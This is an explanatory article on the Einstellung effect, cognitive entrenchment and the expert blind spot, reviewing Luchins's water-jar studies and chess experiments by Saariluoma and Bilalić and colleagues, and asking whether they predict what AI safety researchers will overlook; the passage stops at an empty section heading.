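# The Einstellung effect and expert blind spots, and whether they predict what AI safety researchers will miss

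## What are the Einstellung effect, cognitive entrenchment and the expert blind spot?

The Einstellung effect, also called the set effect, is the failure to find a better solution to a problem because a familiar one has already come to mind. *Einstellung* is German for "attitude". The American psychologist Abraham Luchins first demonstrated the effect in 1942, using arithmetic puzzles about pouring water between jars. Later researchers found it in chess players, including very good ones, and it became part of an older debate over whether expertise makes people less flexible. Two other terms belong to that debate. Cognitive entrenchment is the management scholar Erik Dane's term for high stability in a person's knowledge of a field. "Expert blind spot" is a looser term for what people miss because they are experts.

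An Einstellung effect happens to one person on one problem and may end within a minute, sometimes as soon as someone removes the familiar solution. Cognitive entrenchment describes a person's knowledge, whether or not they are working on a problem, and could last a specialist's whole career. "Expert blind spot" has no single definition. It generally means anything relevant that a person misses because of expertise, but education researchers use it for an expert's failure to see what beginners find hard.

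### Schemas and mental sets

The Einstellung effect, cognitive entrenchment and the expert blind spot all rest on the idea of a schema, an organised body of knowledge in memory that a familiar situation calls up and that guides what a person notices and does. Most adults have a schema for eating in a restaurant, so they expect to be seated, to get a menu and to pay at the end without working this out each time. The same knowledge can mislead them. In a café where customers order at the counter, a newcomer may sit waiting for a waiter even though the sign about ordering is in plain view. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe a circular process of this kind. Once a person recognises a situation as familiar, the matching schema becomes active and directs attention to whatever is relevant to it. What the person then notices confirms that the schema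 was the right one.

A mental set is the readiness to apply a method that has worked on similar problems. It is usually harmless. In Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, Bilalić and McLeod give the example of a cook who has found a way to peel garlic that works, and so has no reason to try others on every new clove. Writers often use "mental set" and "Einstellung effect" interchangeably, but the effect occurs only when a better solution exists and the set keeps the person from finding it.

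*Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* distinguishes short-term mental sets, which come from repeating one solution over a short period, from long-term sets, which come from previous knowledge, especially expertise in a domain. Luchins's volunteers had short-term sets, while chess masters, doctors and engineers have long-term ones. Claims about experienced professionals depend on long-term sets, even though the resulting block may last no longer than it did in Luchins's laboratory.

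### Being blocked and not knowing

Suppose a commuter drives to work on the ring road every morning, although a side street would get her there sooner. She may not know about the side street, or she may know the area well enough to find it but stop thinking once the ring road comes to mind. Her behaviour on an ordinary morning is the same either way, so we have to close the ring road to tell which explanation is right. If she then goes straight to the side street, she could have found it all along.

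Experimenters do the same thing with pairs of problems. A critical problem can be solved with either the familiar method or a better one. An extinction problem looks the same, but only the better method solves it. (Chess researchers call these "2-solution" and "1-solution" problems.) Someone who uses the familiar method on the critical problem and then finds the better one on the extinction problem had the ability throughout, and only in that case is it fair to say that the familiar solution got in the way.

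An extinction problem removes the familiar solution to test whether it was blocking a better one. In 1990 the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave chess players a position with a well-known route to checkmate and two shorter ones, and most of them missed the shorter ones. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet pointed out in *Inflexibility of Experts* that he did not follow it with a version without the well-known route, so his players might have been blocked, or they might never have learned the pattern behind the shorter mates. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet included an extinction problem in their own experiment, and every expert who had overlooked the shorter mate then found it.

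Failure on the extinction problem is harder to interpret. A person who fails it may lack the ability to solve it, or the old method may still be keeping them from finding the new one, even though the old one no longer works. Many of Luchins's volunteers declared the problem insoluble. He could rule out inability only because a control group that had not practised the long method solved it with little trouble. Researchers can show the effect by retesting the same person, which risks a little learning between problems, or by comparing two groups, which works only if the groups are alike to begin with.

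The Einstellung effect applies when a person would have found the better method had the familiar one been absent, whether or not they had learned it beforehand. In the jar puzzles, the better method was a single subtraction that almost anyone could work out on the spot, whereas the short checkmate required a pattern that none of the average players in the study found, even with nothing to distract them. The effect does not cover a scientist who has never met a technique from another field and could not have devised it, or one who considers the technique and rejects it. Teaching helps someone who does not know a method, but it may do little for someone who knows it and never thinks of it.

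### Functional fixedness and negative transfer

Two similar ideas are easy to confuse with the Einstellung effect. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* lists all three as interrelated terms for the ways prior knowledge can impair problem solving.

Functional fixedness is the tendency to think of an object's usual function and overlook other uses that would help. The standard example is the psychologist Karl Duncker's candle problem, which *How can I use it?* describes. Participants have to fix a candle to a wall and light it, using only a matchbox and a box of thumbtacks. The answer is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it, but people struggle to see that a container can serve as a shelf. Some objects are more prone to this than others. A piece of string has many possible uses, while a traffic light has hardly any beyond its normal one. In both functional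 fixedness and the Einstellung effect, the solver has the necessary knowledge and fails to use it. But someone stuck on the candle problem knows they are stuck, whereas someone who applies a practised method to a critical problem gets an answer that works.

Negative transfer is worse performance on a new task because of what a person learned on an old one. A driver who hires a car with the indicator stalk on the other side of the steering wheel will switch on the wipers when she means to signal, but she notices immediately and stops doing it after a few junctions. Most negative transfer is easy to spot and correct in this way because performance visibly suffers. Bilalić and colleagues treat the Einstellung effect as an unusual case because the old method still works on a critical problem, only less well than another method would, so the person has no cue to look further.

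### Cognitive entrenchment

*Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (Dane, 2010) defines cognitive entrenchment as a high level of stability in a person's schemas for a field of knowledge or practice. Entrenchment comes in degrees and is specific to a field, so a surgeon might have very fixed schemas for operating and quite loose ones for cooking. Stable schemas are not necessarily mistaken, and may have stayed the same for years because they kept working.

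Dane proposed that cognitive entrenchment varies with a person's task environment and focus of attention as well as their expertise, and that experts can therefore avoid the inflexibility that people associate with them.

Entrenchment and the Einstellung effect can each occur without the other. Luchins's volunteers showed the effect after a handful of practice puzzles, far too few to entrench anyone. A specialist with very stable schemas may go for years without meeting a problem on which those schemas hide a better solution. Entrenchment plausibly makes the effect more frequent, because stable schemas will keep bringing the same solution to mind first, but that claim needs its own evidence, and one missed solution cannot establish it. A forecast that experienced people in some profession will keep missing things for years depends much more on lasting entrenchment than on the momentary Einstellung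 effect.

### The two meanings of "expert blind spot"

The education meaning of "expert blind spot" comes from research on teaching, mostly of mathematics. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001), in *Expert Blind Spot*, argued that people with advanced knowledge of a subject tend to make assumptions about how students learn it that the students' performance contradicts. They saw the failure of the "New Math", an American school reform movement of the 1950s, as an example, because mathematicians built the courses around set theory and number theory, which organise the subject for people who already understand it.

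Their better evidence is a task in which 105 teachers ranked mathematics problems from easiest to hardest for their students. Some problems were bare equations, and others were in words or told a story. In separate tests, ninth-grade students who had finished a year of algebra solved fewer than 30% of the equations but more than half of the verbal problems. The 39 high school teachers expected the opposite, reasoning that an equation was "pure math" while a story first had to be translated into an equation. Their rankings had no correlation with how the students did. The 30 middle school teachers, who had taken less mathematics after leaving school, came much closer, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would be perfect agreement).

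Middle school teachers also spend their days with younger pupils, so this comparison alone cannot show that mathematical knowledge causes the error. Nathan and Petrosino's *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* tested that link more directly in 48 trainee secondary teachers. Trainees with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to believe that students must master equations before they can tackle story problems, regardless of their programme or what they planned to teach. This is still a correlation in a small sample.

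Nathan and colleagues connect the expert blind spot to the Einstellung effect, noting that expertise can act as a mental set and keep experts on the procedures that are efficient for them. Even so, the education meaning of the term has little to do with what experts miss in their own work. The high school teachers presumably had no trouble with the story problems. They wrongly predicted what other people would find difficult, which is different from missing a better solution themselves. The question of what safety researchers will overlook concerns the broad meaning, which doesn't specify whether experts miss things because of a momentary block, entrenched schemas, or some other effect of expertise.

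### The question about safety researchers

A safety researcher here means someone who runs experiments on machine-learning systems to make them behave as intended. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that acquire their abilities by learning to predict text. Researchers train the models further to improve their behaviour, test them for bad behaviour, and inspect their internal computations for clues to what they are doing. A new kind of AI system would be one whose design, training or use differs enough from current ones that existing safety methods may not work on it. A system that kept learning after its release might be an example, because it would have changed since its developers tested it.

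Bilalić and colleagues collect several versions of an old worry that experience can hinder people. The psychologist Robert Sternberg counted rigidity among the drawbacks of expertise. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, wrote that the people behind fundamental inventions have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change". According to theories of skill, practice makes a response fast, nearly effortless and hard to stop once it has begun, which is a disadvantage when a task has the usual features but needs an unusual response. A researcher with ten years of practice on one family of models might therefore use the usual methods on a different sort of model. Research on expertise suggests the opposite, that learning a field gives people more methods and makes them better at noticing small differences between cases, so the most experienced people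 should be the least likely to get stuck on a familiar method.

A new kind of system could also put researchers in one of two situations, which experiments on flexibility treat separately. The old methods might still give acceptable results, so nobody looks for better methods. Or the task might have changed so much that the old methods fail, and researchers would have to abandon them and develop new ones.

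## What did the water-jar experiments show?

In Luchins's puzzle, the solver has three empty, unmarked jars, A, B and C, and unlimited water. The solver knows only how much each jar holds when full, and must measure out an exact amount by filling jars and pouring from one into another. Volunteers usually solve the puzzle on paper, reading the three capacities and a target amount and writing down the steps.

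In one problem, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, pours off enough to fill A, which leaves 106, and then fills C twice from the rest, which leaves 100. The formula is B − A − 2C. After several problems with this formula, Luchins gave a critical problem, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The practised formula still works, because 49 − 23 − 6 is 20, but A − C also works and takes one pour instead of three. Later he gave an extinction problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. Here the practised formula gives 42, and only A − C gives 25.

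A Japanese paper on the task, *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), reprints the whole 1942 series. It had a warm-up problem with two jars and then these ten:

| Type | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | works | none |
| Practice | 14 | 163 | 25 | 99 | works | none |
| Practice | 18 | 43 | 10 | 5 | works | none |
| Practice | 9 | 42 | 6 | 21 | works | none |
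| Practice | 20 | 59 | 4 | 31 | works | none |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | works | A − C |
| Critical | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | works | A + C |
| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | fails | A − C |
| Critical | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | works | A + C |
| Critical | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | works | A − C |

The series ends with two more critical problems, which test whether people go back to the long method when they have just had to give it up. Half of the critical problems need addition and half need subtraction, so no single replacement formula solves them all.

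*On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) traced the idea to unpublished experiments that Karl Zener and Karl Duncker (known for the candle problem) ran in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. Their subjects also missed an obvious solution after practising a different one. Luchins later tested thousands of people of all ages and levels of schooling for the same effect.

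### Luchins's results

More than 80% of the people who had done the practice problems used the long method on the critical problems. On the extinction problem, 64% of the practiced group found no solution, compared with 5% of a control group that skipped the practice. Bilalić and colleagues report these figures from a 1959 book by Luchins and his wife, Edith Luchins. Shulman cites a similar result from another of Luchins's samples, in which college freshmen used the long method for 77% of their solutions to the first two critical problems and for at least 60% after the extinction problem.

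The strongest evidence in the original work is that 64% of the people who had practised failed a problem that needed a single subtraction, compared with 5% of those who had not.

In *On Being Wertheimer's Student*, a memoir of his years with the Gestalt psychologist Max Wertheimer, Luchins recalled that one of his thesis examiners said such large differences were impossible and something must be wrong with the research. Luchins's adviser challenged the examiner to pick any class and watch. Luchins ran the experiment in one of the examiner's own large classes, and a show of hands indicated that most students had used the roundabout method. The examiner still suspected an uncontrolled variable, and at the thesis defence he read out contradictory results from a third-grade class. Luchins replied that the procedure had been different, and that most children in some fourth-grade classes could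 not solve the problems at all.

A show of hands is weak evidence, but Luchins's reply about the children is somewhat persuasive. A child who never works out B − A − 2C cannot form a habit of using it, so the experiment only tests people who can solve the practice problems.

### Later repetitions

Other researchers have repeated the finding many times and in several formats. *Metakognitivne procjene težine Luchinsovih problema s posudama s vodom*, a Croatian thesis (Jurić, 2016), summarises two of these studies. In 1990 Neuliep found an effect about as large as the original, 45 years later. Men and women were equally prone to it, though there was some evidence that it lasted longer in women. In 1991 Ransopher and Thompson found that the effect was equally strong in two groups of adults matched on verbal intelligence, one with an average age of 21 and the other 68.

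The Japanese paper is more informative about the size of the effect because it covers the same test at the same university over fifteen years. Science students there solved four, two or no practice problems and then two critical problems. The paper reports how many used the short method on both critical problems.

| Year | After 4 practice problems | After 2 | After none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 9 of 41 | 21 of 49 | 27 of 39 |
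| 1989 | 4 of 39 | 13 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| 1990 | 2 of 41 | 12 of 36 | 18 of 42 |
| 2003 | 1 of 31 | 2 of 31 | 13 of 30 |

Many students missed the short method even without practice. In 2003, fewer than half of the unpractised students used it on both problems, down from about 70% in 1988, so practice accounts for only part of the 1 in 31 result from 2003. A fairer measure of its effect is the gap between students who had four practice problems and students who had none. That gap stayed between about 38 and 47 percentage points in all four years, which is a large and stable effect for four short puzzles. These figures don't show why unpractised students used the short method less often in 2003 than in 1988.

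*同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* also points out that two of the 1942 problems have a solution Luchins did not intend. In the first practice problem, filling C nine times from B leaves 100, and in the second critical problem, six jars of C make 18. The Japanese version removed both. Few people probably chose to fill a jar nine times, and the effect still appeared after the correction.

### More practice

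Luchins believed that the number of practice problems made no difference as long as there was at least one. Crooks and McNeil (2009) noted in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* that he never gave systematic evidence for this, and they tested the claim.

Two theories gave reasons to expect a different result. The psychologist Yuko Munakata proposed that each use of a strategy strengthens its trace in memory, so the more often people have used it, the harder it is to displace. Stuart Marcovitch and Philip Zelazo proposed that flexibility falls with practice and then recovers, because a strategy that has become automatic takes less attention and leaves the person free to reflect and override it. They had seen that pattern in babies who searched for a hidden object, and it took the babies only six to eleven trials.

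Crooks and McNeil recruited 107 undergraduates but dropped ten because of errors in running the experiment and sixteen because they had already heard of the water jars. They randomly assigned the remaining 81 to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems, followed by two critical problems, an extinction problem and two more critical problems. The students worked alone at computers, with instructions to be as quick as they could while staying accurate.

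| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both early critical problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short method on both later critical problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Crooks and McNeil gave each student a score out of five, with one point for each use of the short method on a critical problem and one for solving the extinction problem. The average score fell in a roughly straight line as practice increased, with no sign of a recovery. This line accounted for 71% of the variation between the groups. They concluded that Luchins had been wrong.

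Luchins was less wrong than the straight line suggests, because it describes a combined score whose separate measures behave differently. On the early critical problems, a single practice problem cut the share of students using the short method from 76% to 22%, leaving little room for a further drop. If Luchins was thinking of whether people take up the habit, one problem does seem to produce most of the effect. Extra practice matters more for whether people can drop the habit when it fails. Almost everyone given up to ten practice problems solved the extinction problem, but more than half of those given forty did not.

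The groups were small. The percentages imply 9 to 21 students in each, so the 22% is 2 students out of 9 and the 43% is 6 out of 14. The fall on the extinction problem was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The bottom row also needs some caution, because its percentages add up to about 52 students, while the text of Crooks and McNeil's paper gives 44.

Students given forty practice problems had also worked longer than the others, so they might have been tired or bored. Crooks and McNeil thought this a minor factor, because the difference was never more than half an hour and the students solved their fortieth problem faster than their first. But speed on familiar problems does not show that they had the energy to look for something new, and Crooks and McNeil accepted that a later study should separate the effects of practice from those of fatigue or boredom.

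Older work had similar results. Jurić describes a 1958 experiment in which Gardner and Runquist gave people 5, 10 or 20 problems with the same solution and then one that needed a different solution. The more practice people had, the faster they solved the last of the familiar problems and the slower they solved the new one. This experiment came before the one by Crooks and McNeil, who thought they were the first to vary the amount of practice properly. In Jurić's own experiment with 60 people, the long method was also most common after ten practice problems and least common after none.

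After five practice problems, all 11 of Crooks and McNeil's students solved the extinction problem, whereas 64% of Luchins's volunteers failed it. Some of the difference may come from who was tested and how. Luchins tested schoolchildren as well as adults, in groups, while Crooks and McNeil's students all attended a private university and worked alone. Luchins's finding that people readily keep a practised method that still works is more secure than his finding that they get stuck when it stops working. The share who get stuck ranges from most to none across studies.

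### What people learn from the practice problems

The amount of practice doesn't fully explain mental set, because people can solve the same problems with different strategies. In *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set on the Water Jar Task*, Winter and Ohlsson identified several common strategies and found that people who used specific, step-by-step ones were more likely to show a mental set than people who used general heuristics (rules of thumb). For example, one person might memorise "fill the big one, take off the first, take off the little one twice", while another starts each problem from the jar closest to the target. The memorised steps are quick and accurate until the type of problem changes, whereas the general heuristic still applies.

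This is a correlation, and people who prefer general heuristics may differ in other ways from people who prefer recipes. If it holds up, it limits what we can infer from the dose results. Practicing five or forty problems with the same solution is about as efficient a way to learn a recipe as any. Professional training usually mixes recipes with general methods, and the jar experiments show little about people whose practice was varied.

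### The jars as a test of personality

By 1950 several psychologists were using the water jars to measure "rigidity", which they defined as an inability to shift to a new method when the old one is no longer appropriate. A working test would have been an easy way to identify inflexible people, but the studies Shulman reviewed give good reasons to doubt that the test worked.

Most of the water-jar experiments showed that a person's result depended on how the experimenter had just treated them, which is a reason to doubt that the test measures character. Robert Harris put his subjects under stress by being rude to them, by giving them a problem with no solution, or by telling them that a personality test had revealed "strong, unconscious, neurotic tendencies". They took longer than an unstressed group to solve the extinction problem. Emory Cowen found that people given an unflattering account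 of their personality used the long method more than people given praise. Richard Christie got a similar result by frustrating people with an unsolvable task, as did Luchins and Milton Rokeach by giving people less time. The instructions and the materials matter too. Crooks and McNeil mention that Luchins weakened the effect by warning students "don't be blind", and Jurić mentions a later study that weakened it with real jars.

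Some evidence did link rigidity on the jars to personality. Meer and Gebhard sorted people into secure and insecure personalities, and everyone who failed to solve the extinction problem was in the insecure group. Cowen and Thompson linked rigidity on the jars to signs of limited imagination and narrow interests on the Rorschach inkblot test. Anxious people may arrive at the laboratory already in the state that Harris had to produce by insulting his subjects. But then the jars would be detecting anxiety, and only in people who happened to find the test threatening.

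The test also had no agreed score. Some researchers counted long solutions on the critical problems, some timed the extinction problem, and others counted the people who used the long method every time. These measures can give different results for the same person. Harris's stressed subjects were slower on the extinction problem but no more likely to use the long method on the critical one. In Crooks and McNeil's experiment, none of the ten students with ten practice problems used the short method on both early critical problems, which suggests rigidity, yet all ten solved the extinction problem, which suggests flexibility. Counting long solutions also does little to distinguish people when over 80% of them behave the same way.

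Luchins did not think he was measuring a trait. According to Shulman, he attributed the effect to special factors in the situation, not to a general human tendency. Lindorfer, in *Mich interessiert nur eine Wissenschaft, die das lebendige intellektuelle und soziale Dasein*, similarly describes Luchins's later career as a patient search for the conditions that move people from rigid to flexible behaviour, instead of assuming that a fixed inventory of traits governs them. The evidence supports Luchins on this point, so nobody could use the jars to predict which scientists or engineers will be inflexible.

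### How much does the long method cost?

In 1942 Luchins described what happens when "instead of the individual mastering the habit, the habit masters the individual". The critical problems are poor evidence for anything so strong, because the long method gives the right answer and a person who has just used it five times can apply it in seconds. Shulman, who made this objection in 1951, thought that looking for the short method would probably take longer than using the long one.

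Jurić's timings partly support him. On the first critical problem, people who used the short method were no faster than people who used the long one. On the second they were faster, so the short method did save time once a person knew it. People who used the long method did not rate the problems as any harder. When people have so little to gain and are told to work quickly, as in Crooks and McNeil's experiment, it is sensible to stay with a method that works. Some of the 80% may have been able to see the short method but had no reason to look for it.

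The results after the extinction problem in Crooks and McNeil's experiment fit this reading. All the students who had done ten practice problems found the short method when they had to, but only 60% of them used it on both of the next two problems. The rest can hardly have been blind to a method they had just used. Habit and indifference probably each explain some of this.

Shulman wanted a task in which the long way was noticeably more tiring, so that people would have a real motive to switch. He had already tried something similar with ten rats. They learned to reach food by a short straight path, and after ten runs he used a harness to make them take a long zigzag path about fifty times. When he took the harness off, they used the long path far more than they had at the start. The extra effort did not stop the habit, but the result is not clear-cut, because the forced runs might also have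 taught the rats that the short path was closed.

The extinction problem avoids the difficulty because the long method does not solve it. The 64% failure rate is therefore better evidence of real blocking than the 80%, although later students came nowhere near 64% until they had done forty practice problems.

### From minutes of practice to years

The volunteers in these experiments had held the habit for no more than about an hour, and most had never seen the puzzle before. Bilalić and colleagues point out that solving a few introductory problems hardly makes someone an expert. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023) notes that studies of how to overcome the effect have mainly used abstract tasks such as water jars and anagrams, and tries to study the question in computer programming instead.

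Crooks and McNeil's results stop at forty problems, and the theories they tested disagree about the effect of much longer practice, such as a professional's ten years of experience. If practice only strengthens the old method, the professional should be much less flexible than the students. If practice eventually frees attention for reflection, flexibility should return, though Crooks and McNeil allowed that forty problems might be too few to reach that point. A professional has also learned many methods, while the students had learned one. Only experiments on people who have spent years in a field can settle which of these matters most.

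## Do chess experts miss better moves, and does more skill make it worse?

Chess suits this question because many players have practised for years and their skill is measured unusually precisely. Each competitive player has an Elo rating, which rises after wins and falls after losses. The average rating is 1500 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings are spread, is 200, so a player rated 2100 is three standard deviations above the average.

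The gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how they will do against each other. By the usual formula, a player who is *d* rating points ahead can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, counting a draw as half. A lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 600 gives 97% at any level of the game, so researchers can state the Einstellung effect as a loss of rating points. Suppose a player rated 2300 finds a certain move only as often as a player rated 1700 does, and the only difference is that the stronger player's position also contains a familiar alternative. That alternative has lowered the stronger player's performance by about 600 points.

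### Saariluoma's experiments

Saariluoma modelled his 1990 experiments on the water-jar studies, replacing the long pouring formula with the smothered mate. In a smothered mate, the attacker gives up the queen to force an enemy piece onto the king's last escape square, then checkmates the trapped king with a knight. Coaches widely teach it to young players.

According to Bilalić and colleagues, Saariluoma gave players four problems with a smothered mate, then a critical problem with a smothered mate and two shorter wins. Ten of the 12 players missed both shorter wins. He then had half of the players practise one shorter win and half the other, and showed them the critical problem again. Both groups used the win they had just practised and overlooked the other shorter win.

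Saariluoma also compared two matched groups of six players. One group saw positions with both a familiar solution and a better one, and chose the familiar solution 67% of the time and the better one only 11% of the time. The other group saw nearly the same positions, with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and found the better solution 69% of the time.

The smothered-mate experiment had no extinction problem, but in this one the positions Saariluoma gave to the second group served much the same purpose. He did not retest the players who had failed, so the comparison depends on two very small groups being equally skilled. Bilalić and colleagues also raise stronger objections. Saariluoma told players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which gave them a reason to stop at the first one, and only three of his players were rated above 2100. The players who resisted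 fixation were a master and a grandmaster, so skill might have protected them.

In one of Saariluoma's positions, published in The Independent's *Chess* column, most reasonably good players soon see a smothered mate in five moves. There is also a mate in four, which starts with the same two moves and then captures a piece with check. When the experimenter tells them there is a quicker mate, even strong players may deny it. One excuse, also given in the column, is that a player who has found one forced mate doesn't need a shorter one.

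### The smothered mate and the shorter mate

Bilalić and colleagues improved on Saariluoma's experiments. They recruited players from clubs in Oxford, Tuzla and Sarajevo and at the Bosnian team championship, including six Grandmasters. They left out the practice problems because players at this level already know the smothered mate. They also asked explicitly for the shortest way to win, set no time limit, and had the players think aloud.

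The critical problem had a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three. Both begin with the same queen check. In the shorter one, the queen then moves towards the king without giving check, and Black cannot stop mate on the next move. The extinction problem was the same position with a black bishop moved to stop the smothered mate but not the shorter one. Experts who missed the three-move mate on the critical problem then tried the extinction problem. The experimenters gave a separate group of weaker players only the extinction problem, to measure how hard the three-move mate is to find without the distraction.

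| Group | Average rating | Players | Found the short mate on the critical problem | Found it on the extinction problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 6 | 100% | not needed |
| International Masters | 2443 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 2129 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | 8 | not given | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | 8 | not given | 13% |
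| Class C | 1506 | 8 | not given | 0% |

None of the 11 Candidate Masters found the short mate while the smothered mate was available, and all 11 found it afterwards. The groups are small, but this result is unlikely to be due to chance. Five of the eight Class A players, who are more than 200 points weaker, found the short mate when there was no smothered mate to distract them. If each Candidate Master had the same 63% chance of finding it, the odds of all 11 failing would be about one in 50,000. The Class A rate is uncertain with only eight players, but even if it were 25%, all 11 would fail only about 4% of the time.

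All the players, including the Grandmasters, noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who found one searched for about as long as those who didn't. The Grandmasters took a median of 7 seconds, the Masters and International Masters who succeeded took 9 or 10, and the players who failed gave up after 8 or 9. Bilalić and colleagues conclude from this that the stronger players did not succeed by trying harder.

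Candidate Masters might have found the three-move mate on the critical problem if they had searched for two minutes. They needed 120 seconds on average to find it on the extinction problem, but on the critical problem they searched for about 8 seconds before settling for the smothered mate. If a longer search would have worked, the familiar solution hurt them partly by giving them a good reason to stop. The equal search times explain why one expert beat another, but they don't show that a longer search would have failed. Recordings of players' eye movements are relevant because they show where the players looked during those few seconds.

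### Three standard deviations

To estimate the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues matched each group of experts on the critical problem with the weaker players who did about as well on the extinction problem. International Masters (50% success) performed like Class A players (63%), Masters (18%) like Class B players (13%), and Candidate Masters like Class C players (both 0%). The experts in each pair were about three standard deviations stronger and would beat the weaker players almost every time, but the familiar mate had reduced their performance to about the same level.

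The estimate is rough, because one more success among the Class B players would have doubled their score from 13% to 25%. The comparison for Candidate Masters is weaker still. Two scores of zero would match however large the gap was, so three standard deviations is closer to a minimum for them. The estimate also compares experts who stopped after a few seconds with weaker players who could take as long as they liked. It is a fair measure of how much the familiar solution harms performance in practice, but it includes the effect of stopping early.

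### Positions from ordinary play

The smothered mate is one of the most memorable patterns in chess, and the two mates in that problem share a first move, so players had to spot the difference in a position they could only imagine. Bilalić and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with more ordinary positions, in which the familiar and better solutions start with different moves. Three of the positions came from Saariluoma and two were new. In one, a knight check wins a rook for a knight, but the better move is a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate. Players had five minutes for each position and were told to find the best move, as in a real game.

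The 36 experts were new to the research, with 12 in each of three groups. The weaker players were the same 24 as before. The fifth position was much easier than the others and every expert solved it, so the main comparison uses the other four.

| Experts, with the familiar move available | Found the best move | Weaker players, without the familiar move | Found the best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters and Grandmasters | 92% | Class A | 91% |
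| Masters | 69% | Class B | 66% |
| Candidate Masters | 35% | Class C | 47% |

Every expert who missed a best move found it on the extinction version. The gap was again about three standard deviations, but it now came from four problems and without the zeros, so the estimate no longer depends on a single position. Experts also found these problems easier than the smothered mate, and about a third of the Candidate Masters' answers were right.

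In the smothered-mate experiment, every player had seen the familiar solution first, but here the strongest players often saw the best move at once. International Masters and Grandmasters did so 50% of the time on average, Masters 25% and Candidate Masters 9%. Players who see the best move immediately never have to get past the familiar one, so part of the strong players' advantage is that they avoid the trap altogether.

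Stronger players were also more likely to find the best move after missing it at first. On three of the four problems, some players saw the best move at once. Among those who did not, International Masters and Grandmasters later found it in 11 of 12 cases, Masters in 13 of 24 and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32. On the fourth problem nobody saw the best move at once, and the players who eventually found it had an average rating of 2357, compared with 2242 for those who did not.

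### Does more skill make it worse?

More skilled players missed fewer of the better moves in both experiments. Bilalić and colleagues estimated that each drop of 100 rating points divided the odds of finding the short mate by 3.67 in the smothered-mate experiment, and the odds of finding the better move by 1.82 in the ordinary positions. Psychologists who worried that expertise brings rigidity would have expected the odds to rise as ratings fell.

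All six Grandmasters found the short mate, but the fitted curve gives an average Grandmaster only a 0.64 probability of finding it, compared with 0.32 for International Masters, 0.12 for Masters and 0.01 for Candidate Masters. If 0.64 is right, six Grandmasters out of six would succeed about 7% of the time, so the perfect score may be partly luck. On one of the ordinary positions, which was harder, a quarter of the International Masters and Grandmasters missed the best move. The evidence supports a smaller effect in Grandmasters, but it does not show that they are immune.

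In the matched comparisons from both experiments, International Masters, Masters and Candidate Masters all performed like players roughly 550 to 630 points below them. The familiar solution therefore lowered the performance of strong and less strong experts by about the same number of rating points. That drop did less harm to the stronger players, because someone at 2500 who plays like a 1900 will still find most of the moves that an average player finds hard. The same handicap would leave a Grandmaster at about 1950, close to the Class A players, 63% of whom solved the extinction problem, which almost exactly matches the 0.64 from the fitted curve. The comparisons are too coarse to show whether the handicap shrinks a little with skill, but they provide no evidence that it grows.

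Players weaker than Candidate Masters did no better on the critical problems, although accounts of the experiments often leave this out. Bilalić and colleagues showed the smothered-mate problem to some of them, and none found the short mate. On the ordinary positions, a few weaker players found some of the best moves, but far fewer than the Candidate Masters did. These results come from two footnotes that don't give the number of players, so they deserve less weight than the main results. Still, they are enough to rule out the simple idea that beginners find the moves masters miss.

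The better move in chess usually takes skill to find, unlike the short method in the water jars. A beginner does not get stuck on the smothered mate in the same way, but is no closer to finding the alternative. Candidate Masters did worse than they would have without the familiar solution, but that does not mean they did worse than less experienced players.

In the easy fifth position, every expert, including the Candidate Masters, solved the critical version. Fewer than half of the Class C players did, although all of them solved the extinction version. Average club players can therefore show the Einstellung effect on a problem that is too easy to cause it in experts. The effect seems to appear on problems where the better solution is within a player's ability but not obvious to them, and these problems get harder as the player improves.

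Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In one position the familiar move was good but another was better, and 8 of the 17 players in each group chose the familiar one. This is limited evidence that expertise makes no difference, because it comes from one problem and the experts' ratings ran from 1876 to 2580, which mixes the levels at which Bilalić and colleagues found the largest differences. The experts also chose better moves overall. Still, the equal scores are a reason for caution about how steeply the effect declines with skill.

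In three other positions, Sheridan and Reingold made the familiar move a blunder, and all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder shows the player that the familiar idea does not work, which gives them a reason to look elsewhere. But in one of the positions that Bilalić and colleagues used, the familiar move leads to a forced loss, and every group of experts still had its lowest score on that position. The difference probably depends on how easily a player can see that the move fails, since a loss several moves later is harder to notice than a defender guarding the mating square.

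### A rejected plan that becomes right again

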